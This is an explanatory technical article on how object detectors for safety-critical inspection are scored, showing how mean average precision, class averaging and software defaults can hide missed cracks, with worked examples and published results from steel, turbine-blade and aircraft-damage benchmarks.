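# Evaluating object detectors for safety-critical inspection by defect type and severity

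## What does an inspection detector do, and how is it scored?

Industrial inspection is the search for flaws in a part or structure before they cause harm. People did this by eye for most of its history, but cameras and software now do a growing share of the work. An object detector is a software model that marks objects in an image with boxes and gives each box a label and a confidence score. In inspection, the objects are defects in things such as rails, turbine blades, steel strip or circuit boards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Structure-Guided Mixed Masked Pretraining and Spatial Continuity Regularization* that automated optical inspection is taking over from manual checks in circuit-board factories, and that object detection is the most widely adopted way of using deep learning for it.

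Two jet-engine failures show why it matters which defect an inspection misses. On 13 February 2018 a fan blade broke in the right engine of a United Airlines Boeing 777 on its way to Honolulu. Nobody aboard was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021) traces the break to a fatigue crack that began on the inside wall of the hollow titanium blade. The engine's manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, had examined that blade twice by thermal acoustic imaging. This method vibrates the blade with sound energy so that the faces of any crack rub together and heat up, and a thermal sensor records the heat as an image for an inspector to read. The 2010 image had a small indication (a mark that may or may not be a flaw) exactly where the crack started, and the 2015 image had a larger one. Both times the inspector attributed the indication to the paint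 used in the test, and the blade went back into service.

Three years later, another blade separated shortly after take-off from Denver, on 20 February 2021, according to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 328 Boeing 777 Engine*. All 239 people aboard were unhurt. Fortune (2023) reported that software had flagged two "low-level indications" in that blade's 2016 images and that an inspector took them for camera noise or loose grit. The blade had flown only 2,979 cycles since that inspection, according to the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, and the rules then required an inspection every 6,500 cycles.

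People made the final decision on both blades. An object detector trained on such images would also have to label flaws as "crack" or "paint", and some of its errors would be much more serious than others. Missing a paint flaw has no consequences. If the detector labels a paint flaw as a crack, an engineer takes a second look, perhaps with ultrasound or X-rays. If it misses a crack, the crack grows until the blade breaks. The same difference applies to stains and cracks on rails.

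### What the detector puts out

For each image, a detector returns a list of predictions. Each has a box (four numbers that define a rectangle), a label from the set of defect types in the training data, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One mode of the current YOLO model returns at most 300 predictions per image, according to its maker, Ultralytics. The confidence score is mainly used to rank predictions. It looks like a probability, but boxes scored 0.8 are not guaranteed to be right eight times in ten. Someone then has to choose an alarm threshold, the confidence above which the inspection line acts on a prediction. Ultralytics sets its online demonstration to 0.25, which is a starting value and isn't specific to cracks.

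Many inspection detectors come from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. Older two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain something, then classify and refine each one. A YOLO model is a one-stage detector, which predicts all boxes and labels in a single pass over the image. That makes it fast enough for a moving production line. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, report between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4 graphics chip, depending on the size of the model, so even the largest processes more than 80 images a second. They also credit the family's popularity to its use of standard operations, which let engineers run the same model in the cloud, on a phone or on a small computer beside the camera. They call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for the company that sells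 it, though its usage figures are consistent with that claim. A company press release, *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (IT Business Net, 2026), reports more than 358 million downloads of the software package.

Ultralytics released YOLO26 in January 2026 and was still recommending it for new projects that November. Its successor, YOLO27, had a waiting list but no launch date. Published work on defects often uses older versions. For example, Wang and colleagues build on YOLOv8.

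YOLO models come pretrained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs labeled with 80 kinds of object, which do not include fatigue cracks. A factory therefore retrains the model on its own images, after people have drawn a box around every defect and named its type. Some newer models skip this retraining and look for whatever a user describes in words. Jocher and colleagues, who offer such a model, consider text prompts a poor fit for novel industrial defects because these are hard to describe concisely.

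### Matching predictions to real defects

The boxes that people draw also serve as the answer key for testing. Inspectors or engineers label a set of images that the detector did not train on, and a program compares the detector's predictions on those images with the labels.

A predicted box almost never matches the labelled one exactly, so the program needs a rule for "close enough". The usual rule is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. For example, a long thin crack might have a labelled box 100 pixels wide and 20 high. A predicted box of the same size that sits 5 pixels too low shares 1,500 square pixels with it. Together the boxes cover 2,500 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 8 pixels too low, the IoU drops to 0.43.

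The most common IoU cut-off is 0.5. Vina's introductory guide, *Mean average precision (mAP) in object detection*, describes this as an overlap of at least 50%, which slightly understates the requirement, because two boxes of equal size must share two thirds of their area to reach an IoU of 0.5.

Matching then follows rules that Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, set out. Each real defect can match only one prediction. If several boxes overlap it well enough, the one with the highest confidence gets the match. The comparison runs separately for each defect type, so the label has to be right as well. Three counts come out of it:

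- A **true positive** is a prediction with the right label and enough overlap with a real defect that no other prediction has taken.
- A **false positive** is any other prediction.
- A **miss**, or false negative, is a real defect left without a match.

A false positive can be a box on clean metal or a second box on a crack that already has a match. Duplicates matter in practice for cracks because, as Wang and colleagues point out, one-stage detectors tend to break a long thin defect into several scattered boxes. A well-placed box with the wrong label counts as two errors. If the detector boxes a crack and labels it "scratch", the program records a false positive for scratches and a miss for cracks. Nobody counts true negatives, since an image has no definite number of places where a defect is absent.

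Precision and recall follow directly from the counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

Precision is the share of predictions that are right. Recall is the share of real defects that the detector finds and labels correctly. Lowering the alarm threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision, because the detector reports more boxes and some of the extra ones are wrong. Ultralytics' *Reading Detection Metrics Honestly*, a lesson for beginners, gives results from four photographs with ten people in them. At a threshold of 0.10, recall for people was 0.80 and precision was 0.63. At 0.25, recall fell to 0.54 and precision rose to 1.00. Four photographs are far too few to judge a model by, as the lesson warns, but the pattern is general.

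### From a ranked list to average precision

Average precision (AP) summarises that trade-off for one defect type across all thresholds. For example, if the test images contain three real cracks, A, B and C, and the detector returns five crack predictions, we sort the predictions from most to least confident and update precision and recall after each one.

| Confidence | What the box covers | IoU | Verdict at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
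|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | crack A | 0.92 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | a stain | 0 | false positive | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | crack B | 0.62 | true positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 0.45 | crack A again | 0.55 | false positive | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 |
| 0.30 | crack C | 0.82 | true positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/3 |

Each row gives the precision and recall that an operator would get by setting the alarm threshold just below that row's confidence. Plotted with recall along the bottom and precision up the side, the rows trace the precision-recall curve, and AP is the area under it. The raw curve has a saw-tooth shape, so the usual convention is to take, at each level of recall, the best precision available at that recall or beyond. Here that leaves three strips, each one third wide, with heights of 1.00, 0.67 and 0.60:

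AP = (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.76

Software packages differ in how they smooth and sample the curve, so two programs can give slightly different values for the same predictions.

A detector gets a higher AP by finding more real defects and by ranking them above false positives. If the detector in the example had missed crack C, the third strip would have no height and AP would fall to 0.56. If it had found all three cracks but given the stain a confidence of 0.20, at the bottom of the list, AP would rise to 0.92, even though the five boxes would be the same.

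A stricter IoU cut-off also changes which boxes count as correct. At 0.65, the box on crack B, with its IoU of 0.62, becomes a false positive and crack B becomes a miss, so AP falls to 0.47. At 0.85 and 0.90, only the box on crack A still counts, and AP is 0.33. At 0.95, no box counts and AP is 0. Averaging AP over the ten cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95, in steps of 0.05, gives 0.48 for the same predictions, compared with 0.76 at 0.50 alone.

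Mean average precision (mAP) is the plain average of AP over all the defect types. In Vina's example, five vehicle types have APs of 0.827, 0.679, 0.355, 0.863 and 0.982, which gives an mAP of 0.741. The suffix gives the IoU rule. **mAP50** uses the single cut-off of 0.5, while **mAP50-95** averages over the ten cut-offs as well as over the types. The Ultralytics run on four photographs had an mAP50 of 0.943 and an mAP50-95 of 0.669, a gap that the lesson attributes to loosely drawn boxes. Papers often give mAP as a percentage and leave the suffix off. The "40.9-57.5 mAP" that Jocher and colleagues report for YOLO26 on COCO is mAP50-95 in per cent, for the smallest and the largest model.

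mAP is a class-averaged score, so a defect type with one example counts as much as a type with a thousand. Common types dominate a pooled score, which counts every defect equally. In the Ultralytics run, which had 17 objects of six types, class-averaged recall was 0.962. Pooling the objects gives a lower recall, about 0.88, because the detector missed two of the ten people, the most common type, and almost nothing else.

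Oksuz and colleagues describe AP as the de facto standard for many detection tasks and competitions, and defect papers have adopted it along with the detectors. Wang and colleagues, for example, report 85.5% mAP50 and 52.3% mAP50-95 for their circuit-board detector. Because mAP50 averages AP across defect types, a detector can have a score like 85.5% and still frequently miss one type.

### Defect type and severity

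An inspection detector normally learns to label defects by type, such as crack, dent, corrosion or missing part. Severity is how bad the consequence would be if the inspection missed a particular defect. Two defects of the same type, such as two cracks, can differ greatly in severity.

American railway law treats a defect's type and its severity separately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defective rails* (2014), a track owner who learns that a rail has a listed defect must have a designated person decide whether the track can stay in use. If it can, trains still may not run over the rail until the owner has replaced or repaired it or started a prescribed remedial action. The prescribed action is set by a table, which the Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Safety Standards; Improving Rail Integrity* (2014) printed in corrected form. The table's rows list defects by name, and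 its columns give the defect's length in inches and the percentage of the rail head's cross-section that it has weakened. A track owner who knows only that a defect is a compound fissure, a fracture that spreads inside the rail head, therefore can't determine which action the law requires.

Size is often a good guide to severity, so engineers in several industries chart the probability of detection against defect size. Position and load also affect severity. The Honolulu blade cracked close to its base, so when it failed the engine lost most of a blade about 40 inches long. The same crack near the tip would have released a much smaller piece of metal.

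Neither the box nor the confidence score measures severity. A box on a surface photograph gives a length if the image scale is known, but it cannot show how much of the rail head has been lost beneath the surface. The confidence score concerns only whether the defect is present and correctly labelled, so a harmless stain can score 0.95 while a dangerous crack that is faint in the image scores 0.30.

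## How can a high average hide missed defects?

mAP takes no account of severity, and it merges all defect types and all confidence levels into one number. A detector can therefore improve its mAP while it gets worse at finding the defects that matter most. The causes lie partly in the definition of mAP and partly in the software that computes it.

### High scores on easy types offset a low one

Suppose a manufacturer tests two detectors on the same images of turbine blades. Both label the same five defect types, with these AP values:

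| Detector | Stains | Scratches | Dents | Corrosion | Cracks | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Detector A ranks first by mAP because its leads on the first four types add up to 0.42, more than its deficit of 0.32 on cracks. Its crack AP could fall further, to 0.44, before the two detectors tied. An engineer who saw only mAP would install detector A, even though it is much worse at detecting cracks, the one defect type that can break a blade.

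The mean does set a floor under the worst type, but a low one. If every other type had a perfect AP of 1, the remaining type could score as little as

lowest possible AP = 1 − k × (1 − mAP)

where k is the number of types. With five types and an mAP of 0.88, the floor is 0.40. With nine types there is no floor at all, so a detector that never finds a crack can still reach 0.88. The longer the list of types, the less the mean reveals about any one of them. On COCO, with its 80 kinds of object, a detector that was perfect on 79 and found nothing of the last kind would score 0.9875.

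Ultralytics similarly warns beginners that an mAP of 0.83 can hide a type with an average precision of 0.40. With five types, one could score as low as 0.15 at the same mAP if the other four scored 1.0.

### Rare types count in full

mAP gives a rare defect type, such as cracks, more weight than its share of the defects, although people often say it discounts rare types. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 defects, of which 10 are cracks and the other 990 are split equally among four common types. A detector that finds all 990 common defects and misses every crack has found 99% of the defects, but its mAP is at most 0.8 because mAP averages the five types equally.

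- Pooled recall counts every defect once: 990 / 1,000 = 99%.
- Class-averaged recall counts every type once: (100% + 100% + 100% + 100% + 0%) / 5 = 80%.

The failure on cracks barely changes the pooled score but lowers the class-averaged score by 20 points. Missing one crack lowers the class-averaged score by 2 points, about 25 times as much as missing one common defect such as a stain, which lowers it by about 0.08 points. mAP is also averaged over classes, so cracks carry a fifth of the weight in detector A's mAP, however few there are. High scores on the other four classes can still offset a low score on cracks.

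Averaging AP across types was meant to treat every type equally. Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, call this desirable but point out a drawback. AP ranks each type's predictions separately, so it never checks whether a confidence of 0.6 for a crack means the same as 0.6 for a stain. They therefore proposed a pooled AP to accompany the usual one. It ranks the predictions for all types in one list and draws one precision-recall curve, so a detector scores well only if its true positives of every type rank above its false positives of any type. This is useful for an inspection line that applies one alarm threshold to every type. But if only 10 of 1,000 defects are cracks, missing all of them would lower the pooled AP by only about 0.01.

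The heavy weight on rare types also makes mAP unstable. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), a medical imaging paper, simulates this effect and finds that swapping two predictions in the ranking could change a type's AP by more than 0.2 when that type had five or fewer real examples. A change of 0.2 in one type's AP moves the mean over five types by 0.04, twice the gap between detectors A and B.

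### A crack weighs the same as a stain

If detector A's scores for cracks and stains were swapped, giving it 0.98 on cracks and 0.54 on stains, its mAP would still be 0.88. This second detector would be far safer, but the two would rank equally by mAP.

Equal weights also make the ranking depend on how defects are divided into types, even when the detectors' boxes stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer merges stains and scratches into one cosmetic type, and each detector scores about as well on it as on the separate types. Detector A's scores on the four types are then roughly 0.975, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.54, and its mAP falls to 0.856. Detector B stays at 0.86 and moves into first place. If the manufacturer instead splits stains into oil stains and water stains, and A scores 0.98 on both, A's mAP rises to 0.897.

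Average precision (AP) also doesn't account for severity within a defect type. Crack AP counts a hairline mark near a blade's tip and a long crack at its base as one defect each. Weighting types by the consequences of a miss is an obvious remedy, but evaluators then have to justify the weights.

### AP covers every threshold, but a line runs at one

AP summarises a detector's performance over the whole range of confidence scores. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) contrasts this with deployment, where users have to fix one threshold, and offers a statistical method for setting it. A detector with a high AP can still perform poorly at that threshold.

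A high average can hide missed defects because AP depends on the order of the predictions and ignores the scores themselves. Suppose a detector finds all ten cracks in the test images with confidences between 0.11 and 0.20, while its most confident false crack gets 0.09. Every real crack ranks above every false one, so crack AP is 1.00. An inspection line that acts on predictions above 0.25 would miss all ten. Detectors can easily end up with lower scores for a defect type that was rare in training, and neither that type's AP nor the mAP reflects this.

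The Ultralytics run on four photographs is a milder case. AP for people at an IoU of 0.5 was a respectable 0.848, but recall for people at a threshold of 0.25 was 0.54.

A larger experiment isolates the effect, because it has only one type of object and so no averaging over types. Asad, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, trained six detectors on the same orchard photographs and scored them on 183 images that contained 1,511 labelled apples. Two of the six had practically the same mAP50: 0.9501 for YOLOv10n and 0.9506 for RT-DETR-L, a detector with a different architecture. The team then read both at a confidence of 0.05. RT-DETR-L found 97% of the apples, but its precision was 0.22, which works out at about 5,000 false boxes, or 28 per image. A common way to combine the two figures is F1, the harmonic mean of precision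 and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

YOLOv10n had the highest F1 of the six, at 0.78. RT-DETR-L's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.36.

The 0.0005 difference in mAP50 did not predict how the two detectors would behave at the same threshold. This does not make RT-DETR-L the worse apple detector, because a threshold of 0.05 is very low, detectors spread their scores differently, and a higher threshold would remove many of the false boxes. Which model ranked first also depended on the metric, since a third model, YOLO11n, led on both mAP50 and mAP50-95.

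Vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction, can return boxes without confidence scores. AP is undefined for this output because it requires ranking detections by score. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding litter and sorting waste, therefore reports precision, recall and F1 for these models and compares them with other detectors evaluated at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25. An inspection team can report the same metrics for detectors that do have scores, once it has chosen an alarm threshold.

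### Different failures can share one AP

Even for a single defect type, detectors that make very different mistakes can have the same AP. Oksuz and colleagues illustrate this with three sets of predictions for the same photograph, all with equal AP. The first set covered every object, but half of its boxes were false. The second had no false boxes but covered only half of the objects. The third had looser boxes than the other two. F1 doesn't separate the first two sets either, since it is 0.67 for both.

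Detector A's crack AP of 0.54 is also ambiguous. With 100 cracks in the test images, it could come from a detector that finds 54 with no false alarms and misses the other 46 at every threshold, or from one that finds all 100 but mixes about 85 false cracks evenly through its list. An engineer could use the second detector by setting a low threshold and having inspectors check all 185 boxes. Lowering the first detector's threshold would not recover the 46 missed cracks, because it produces no boxes for them.

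Because precision cannot exceed 1, a detector's AP cannot exceed the highest recall it reaches. A crack AP of 0.95 therefore guarantees that the detector finds at least 95% of the test cracks at some threshold, although it may also produce many false positives at that threshold. A low AP does not guarantee that the detector's highest recall is low.

### Ways to raise AP without a better detector

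Around 2021 several research groups showed that a team could raise its AP by changing which predictions it submitted. The simplest way is to add low-confidence predictions, because false positives ranked below all the true positives don't lower AP. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten predictions for ten real objects, one of them false. AP is 0.81 if the false prediction has the highest confidence and 0.90 if it has the lowest, the same as if the detector had left it out. In the kidney simulation, too, AP depended on where the false positives ranked and not on how many there were.

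An extra low-confidence box can't lower AP, and occasionally it matches an object. Jena and colleagues call adding such boxes hedging. In their illustration, an image has four objects and the detector gets three of them right, for an AP of 0.75. The detector then adds eight boxes, each a slightly shifted copy of an earlier one, and one happens to match the fourth object. AP rises to 0.875, even though the other seven added boxes are false.

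Leading models that outline objects in COCO photographs can report many more false positives without losing AP. Detectors usually finish by deleting duplicate boxes. In one comparison, lowering the duplicates' scores instead added 5 true positives and 286 false ones, and AP did not fall. The DETR paper had earlier reported a gain of 2 points of mAP from using the model's second choice wherever its first was "background". This in effect made the model report 100 objects in every image.

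*Éclair* (2025) describes a document analysis model that reads the text and layout of a page and does not naturally produce many low-confidence boxes. The model became competitive on mAP only with techniques that raise recall but lower precision, such as reporting several candidates instead of one.

Dave and colleagues exploited a different detail, the limit on predictions per image that benchmarks set to keep evaluation manageable. All types share this limit. In their toy example, the limit is two, and a detector has two predictions of type A with confidence 1.0 and one of type B with confidence 0.8. Keeping the two most confident predictions gives an AP of 1.0 for A and 0 for B, a mean of 0.5. Replacing one A with the B lowers the AP for A to 0.5 but gives B an expected AP of 0.8, so the expected mean rises to 0.65 even though the detector has discarded a correct prediction for a less certain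 one.

The trick also worked on real data. LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs with more than a thousand kinds of object, has a limit of 300 predictions per image. Dave and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most confident predictions of each kind over the whole test set, which left more room under that limit for other kinds. With the model unchanged, AP rose from 22.6 to 23.8, about the gain they would expect from a typical new method at a major conference. AP for rare kinds rose from 12.6 to 15.5. They recommended replacing the limit per image with a limit per kind.

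This second trick is a minor concern for most inspection work. On COCO, which has 80 object types, raising the limit from 100 to as many as 10,000 predictions per image changed AP by only 0.1 points, and a factory usually has far fewer defect types. The trick could matter more in very crowded images. If a rail surface has hundreds of corrosion pits, a detector with a fixed cap on its output drops its least confident boxes first, which could include a faint crack.

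Hedging matters more, but mainly when someone compares detectors. On a working line, the alarm threshold removes the low-confidence boxes, so they neither cause harm nor help. A team that picks a detector for its higher mAP may therefore be choosing it for boxes the team will never see. The current Ultralytics code still takes the highest precision available at each recall or beyond, so false positives ranked below the last true positive have almost no effect on mAP.

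Researchers have proposed scores that close this gap. Oksuz and colleagues designed an error measure, Localisation Recall Precision, that adds one for each false positive and each miss and a fraction for each loosely placed box, then divides the total by the number of all three. The reported value is the lowest error at any confidence threshold, so a tail of low-confidence boxes doesn't affect it. *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (Otani, 2022) instead measures how much correction the detector's output needs in each image to match the correct answer. Its scores agreed with human preferences better than single-image mAP did, and they ranked detectors more consistently across different splits of the data. Otani proposes using the measure alongside mAP rather than replacing it.

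Neither proposal prevents a high average from hiding missed cracks. Oksuz and colleagues average their error measure over defect types, so a good result on stains can still offset a bad one on cracks. Otani's measure weights every image equally. If cracks appear in 10 images out of 1,000, a detector that misses them all does badly on only 1% of the images.

### What happens when the test images contain no cracks

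The examples so far assume that the test set contains some cracks, but it may contain none when cracks are rare. Teams often set aside a random tenth of their images for testing. If only ten images in the collection show a crack, there is about a 35% chance that none of them end up in the test set.

The Ultralytics source code computes AP only for the types that appear in the test labels, so the mean leaves out every other type. In the run on four photographs, the overall mAP50-95 of 0.669 is the average of 6 types, although the model can label 80.

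If someone tested detector A on images without cracks, its mAP would be (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.965, which is 0.085 higher, because the average would exclude its weakest type. The function also ignores predictions for absent types, so detector A could mark cracks all over sound metal without lowering its score.

The software's `maps` property, described as the mAP of each class, also makes the gap harder to notice. It first gives every type the overall mean and then overwrites the types that have results, so a type without test examples keeps the overall mean. For detector A, a program that reads `maps` would receive 0.965 as the score for cracks, even though nobody had tested the detector on cracks and its true score on them is 0.54. This number would look like any other result in a chart or spreadsheet.

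The standard COCO evaluation code also leaves absent types out of the average, but it marks them. A nearly unchanged copy hosted by Hugging Face first fills the results table with −1, then skips any type that has no real objects and averages only the values above −1. The average still rises when a hard type is missing, but anyone who looks up that type finds −1, which can't be an AP. The code handles its scores for small, medium and large objects in the same way, so "AP for small objects" covers only the types that have small examples.

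Both programs treat a type quite differently if the labels contain even one example of it:

| Result | No cracks in the test labels | Cracks in the labels, none predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics mAP | cracks left out of the mean | cracks count as 0 |
| Ultralytics per-type summary | no row for cracks | a row with AP 0 |
| Ultralytics `maps` | the overall mean | 0 |
| COCO code | −1, left out of the mean | cracks count as 0 |

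A single labelled crack can therefore change the mAP considerably. If detector A's test set gained one crack and A produced no crack predictions, its mAP would fall from 0.965 to 0.772. If A found the crack, its mAP would rise to about 0.97. Readers can guard against this by counting the labelled examples of every type before reading any average. The Ultralytics summary gives these counts in an "Instances" column, but it has no row for a type absent from the test set, so readers have to compare the rows with the full list of types.

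### How the software picks the model to keep

mAP affects more than the final comparison. During training, a detector passes over the training images many times, and after each pass the software can test it on a separate set of validation images. It saves the best version so far in a file called `best.pt`, which is normally the one that people go on to use.

"Best" here means the version with the highest "fitness", which the source code defines as a weighted sum of precision, recall, mAP50 and mAP50-95. The weights are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so only mAP50-95 counts. If the table's figures are read as mAP50-95, and a detector scored like B after its 70th pass and like A after its 90th, the file would contain A. Whoever trained it would never have chosen between 0.86 and 0.54 on cracks. If the validation images contained no cracks, crack performance would have had no influence on the selection.

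mAP50-95 also rewards tight boxes. Of two versions that find the same cracks, the software prefers the one that draws them more exactly, and it may even prefer a version that finds slightly fewer. Tight boxes are valuable if an engineer measures crack length from them. For a line that only needs to pull a part aside for a closer look, they are worth much less than another crack found.

Ultralytics' programming guide *Customizing Trainer* shows how to replace the default fitness rule with a few lines of code. Its example switches to mAP50, which is still an average over types. The same method could use the AP for cracks, or the lowest AP of any type, because the software already calculates AP for each type. A team would have to know about the default to think of changing it.

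### The printed precision and recall belong to a different threshold

After a test, the Ultralytics software prints a table with a row for each type present and columns for precision and recall. A reader might take the recall column as the share of cracks that the detector would find in use. It is the share at one particular confidence level, which the software selects as follows:

1. For each type, it works out F1 at 1,000 confidence levels between 0 and 1.
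2. It averages these F1 curves over the types present and smooths the result.
3. It takes the confidence level at which the smoothed average is highest.
4. It reads every type's precision and recall at that level.

In an average F1, as in mAP, high scores on some defect types can offset low scores on others. Suppose four types have an F1 of 0.95 at a confidence threshold of 0.50 and 0.85 at 0.15. Cracks, which the detector reports with lower confidence, have an F1 of 0.40 at 0.50 and 0.70 at 0.15. The average F1 is 0.84 at 0.50 and 0.82 at 0.15, so of these two thresholds the software would choose 0.50, even though it is worse for cracks. The table would then understate how well the detector can perform on cracks at a suitable threshold.

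The printed recall can also be too high. In the run on four photographs, the best average F1 came at a low confidence threshold, where recall for people was 0.80, compared with 0.54 at the software's default threshold for predictions. Ultralytics tells learners not to quote the printed columns as the model's precision. The software also picks the threshold on the same images it reports on, which makes the figures slightly too high, especially when the test set is small.

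The confidence level used for the table is given in the legend of a separate F1 plot, which the software saves by default, and not in the table itself. The confusion matrix, which compares predicted and real defect types, uses a default confidence threshold of 0.25. Crack recall in the table can therefore differ from crack recall calculated from the matrix, even for the same model and images.

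## How much do published scores differ between defect types?

Detector A's scores of 0.98 on stains and 0.54 on cracks are hypothetical, but tests of real detectors show gaps as wide or wider. Several teams published scores by defect type in 2025 and 2026, and the highest was often two or three times the lowest. All their AP values use an IoU cut-off of 0.5.

### Steel benchmarks

Many papers on defect detection report results on NEU-DET, a public set of 1,800 greyscale photographs of hot-rolled steel strip. It has 300 images for each of six defect types, which is why *Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Algorithms for Surface Defect Detection* (2025) describes it as balanced. The labelled boxes are less evenly distributed, because one image can contain several defects. In *TEEP-RCNN*, Rajesh (2026) counted 856 inclusions (foreign material embedded in the steel) and 351 pitted surfaces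 in the training images.

Ezeji and Rijal (2026), in *Real-Time Industrial Defect Detection on Edge Hardware Using Fine-Tuned YOLOv8*, trained four sizes of YOLOv8 on 1,440 of the images and tested them on the other 360. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology-aware sample assignment*, used the same proportions to train and test YOLOv9, and changed only the training rule that decides which candidate boxes count as good examples of a defect. The table gives results for the largest model in each experiment.

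| Defect type | Appearance | Training boxes (Rajesh) | Test boxes (Ezeji and Rijal) | AP, YOLOv8l | Recall, YOLOv8l | AP, modified YOLOv9-e (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | irregular rough areas | 674 | 193 | 0.918 | 0.855 | 0.934 |
| Scratches | narrow, high-contrast lines | 420 | 121 | 0.844 | 0.909 | 0.956 |
| Pitted surface | clusters of small cavities | 351 | 87 | 0.811 | 0.724 | 0.865 |
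| Inclusion | compact dark spots | 856 | 159 | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.876 |
| Rolled-in scale | flakes pressed into the surface | 506 | 132 | 0.556 | 0.450 | 0.699 |
| Crazing | a network of fine cracks | 537 | 162 | 0.506 | 0.323 | 0.459 |
| All types | | | 854 | 0.741 | 0.672 | 0.798 |

Both detectors did worst on crazing, the only one of the six defect types that consists of cracks. YOLOv8l found about 52 of the 162 labelled areas of crazing, although its average recall across the six types was 0.672. Recall was probably measured at the confidence threshold that the Ultralytics software picks from the average F1. A lower threshold might find more crazing, but it would probably also produce many false positives, since the AP for crazing was only 0.506.

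A larger model hardly helps. YOLOv8l has 43.6 million parameters (the values a model learns in training), about 15 times as many as the smallest version. Its AP for crazing was 0.506, compared with 0.476 for the smallest version, and its mAP was 0.741, compared with 0.736.

A different architecture helps somewhat more. Liu and colleagues list NEU-DET results for 16 detectors, including their own. Crazing is the worst type for 14 of them, with an AP between 0.326 and 0.618, although the mAPs of these 14 detectors are between 0.767 and 0.846. The other two have an AP above 0.90 for crazing and below 0.60 for inclusion, the reverse of every other row, so someone probably copied their values in the wrong order.

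GC10-DET, another steel dataset, has ten defect types. Liu and colleagues used 2,294 images and kept a tenth of them, about 230, for testing. They do not report how many test examples each type has.

| Defect type | AP, standard YOLOv9-e | AP, modified YOLOv9-e | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent gap | 0.943 | 0.957 | +0.014 |
| Punching hole | 0.953 | 0.954 | +0.001 |
| Weld line | 0.927 | 0.946 | +0.019 |
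| Waist folding | 0.726 | 0.846 | +0.120 |
| Water spot | 0.791 | 0.777 | −0.014 |
| Rolled pit | 0.480 | 0.759 | +0.279 |
| Oil spot | 0.758 | 0.717 | −0.041 |
| Silk spot | 0.694 | 0.612 | −0.082 |
| Crease | 0.511 | 0.539 | +0.028 |
| Inclusion | 0.390 | 0.314 | −0.076 |
| Mean | 0.717 | 0.742 | +0.025 |

The mean rose by 0.025, which the team presents as a stable gain. Rolled pits alone added 0.028 to the mean, more than the entire net gain, while the detector got worse at four types, including inclusion, its weakest. The change on rolled pits also varies with model size, from −0.036 to +0.209 across the four smaller versions of YOLOv9. Variation this large would be normal if the test images contained only a handful of rolled pits.

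All 14 detectors in the GC10-DET comparison score poorly on inclusion, with APs from 0.182 to 0.471. One of them, EFD-YOLOv4, has an mAP of 0.547 but an AP of 0 for waist folding.

### Turbine blades, aircraft and bridges

In a small test on wind turbine blades, the rarest types scored best. Malikussaid and Gohar (2026), in *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, trained a YOLO26 model on drone photographs of blades. Their 70 test images contain 187 labelled boxes: 84 of dirt, 71 of coating damage, 19 of markings and 13 of missing teeth on vortex generators, the small fins that steer air over a blade. The model's mAP is 0.907. It has perfect precision and recall on both markings and missing teeth, with an AP of 0.995 for each, the highest value the Ultralytics software can produce because of how it samples the end of the precision-recall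 curve.

The paper has no separate figures for dirt and coating damage, which account for 155 of the 187 boxes. Their average AP follows from the others:

(4 × 0.907 − 2 × 0.995) / 2 ≈ 0.82

The same calculation for recall, which is 0.875 overall, gives about 0.75. This estimate is rougher, because the two perfect recalls come from thresholds chosen separately for each rare type. It still suggests that the detector missed about a quarter of the dirt and coating damage, but the published figures don't show how the misses divide between the two. The split matters to a blade's owner because dirt washes off, while damaged coating has to be repaired.

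Fighter aircraft give a wider spread. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *J-DDL*, built a detector on YOLOv8 and trained it on a mixture of real and synthetic pictures of 11 kinds of damage. They tested it on real photographs only. The mAP is 0.652, with these results for some of the types:

| Damage type | Precision | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning strike | 0.455 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
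| Missing fastener | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.821 |
| Bird strike | 0.562 | 0.597 | 0.613 |
| Paint peeling | 0.245 | 0.622 | 0.560 |
| Crack | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Scratch | 0.184 | 0.400 | 0.395 |

The detector missed about two cracks in five. About half of its crack alarms and more than four in five of its scratch alarms were wrong. The near-perfect AP for lightning strikes may rest on very few examples. The paper does not give the counts, but a detector that found all five of five strikes and raised six false alarms would have the reported recall of 1.000 and precision of 0.455. The paper's overall precision of 0.713 doesn't fit the 11 separate precision values, which average 0.53.

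Scores can be similar across defect types. *Multi-stage Bridge Inspection System* (2026) reports a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.918 for concrete cracks, compared with 0.961 and 0.935 for corroded reinforcing bars. The system detects rust partly by its distinctive colour, but it does almost as well on cracks.

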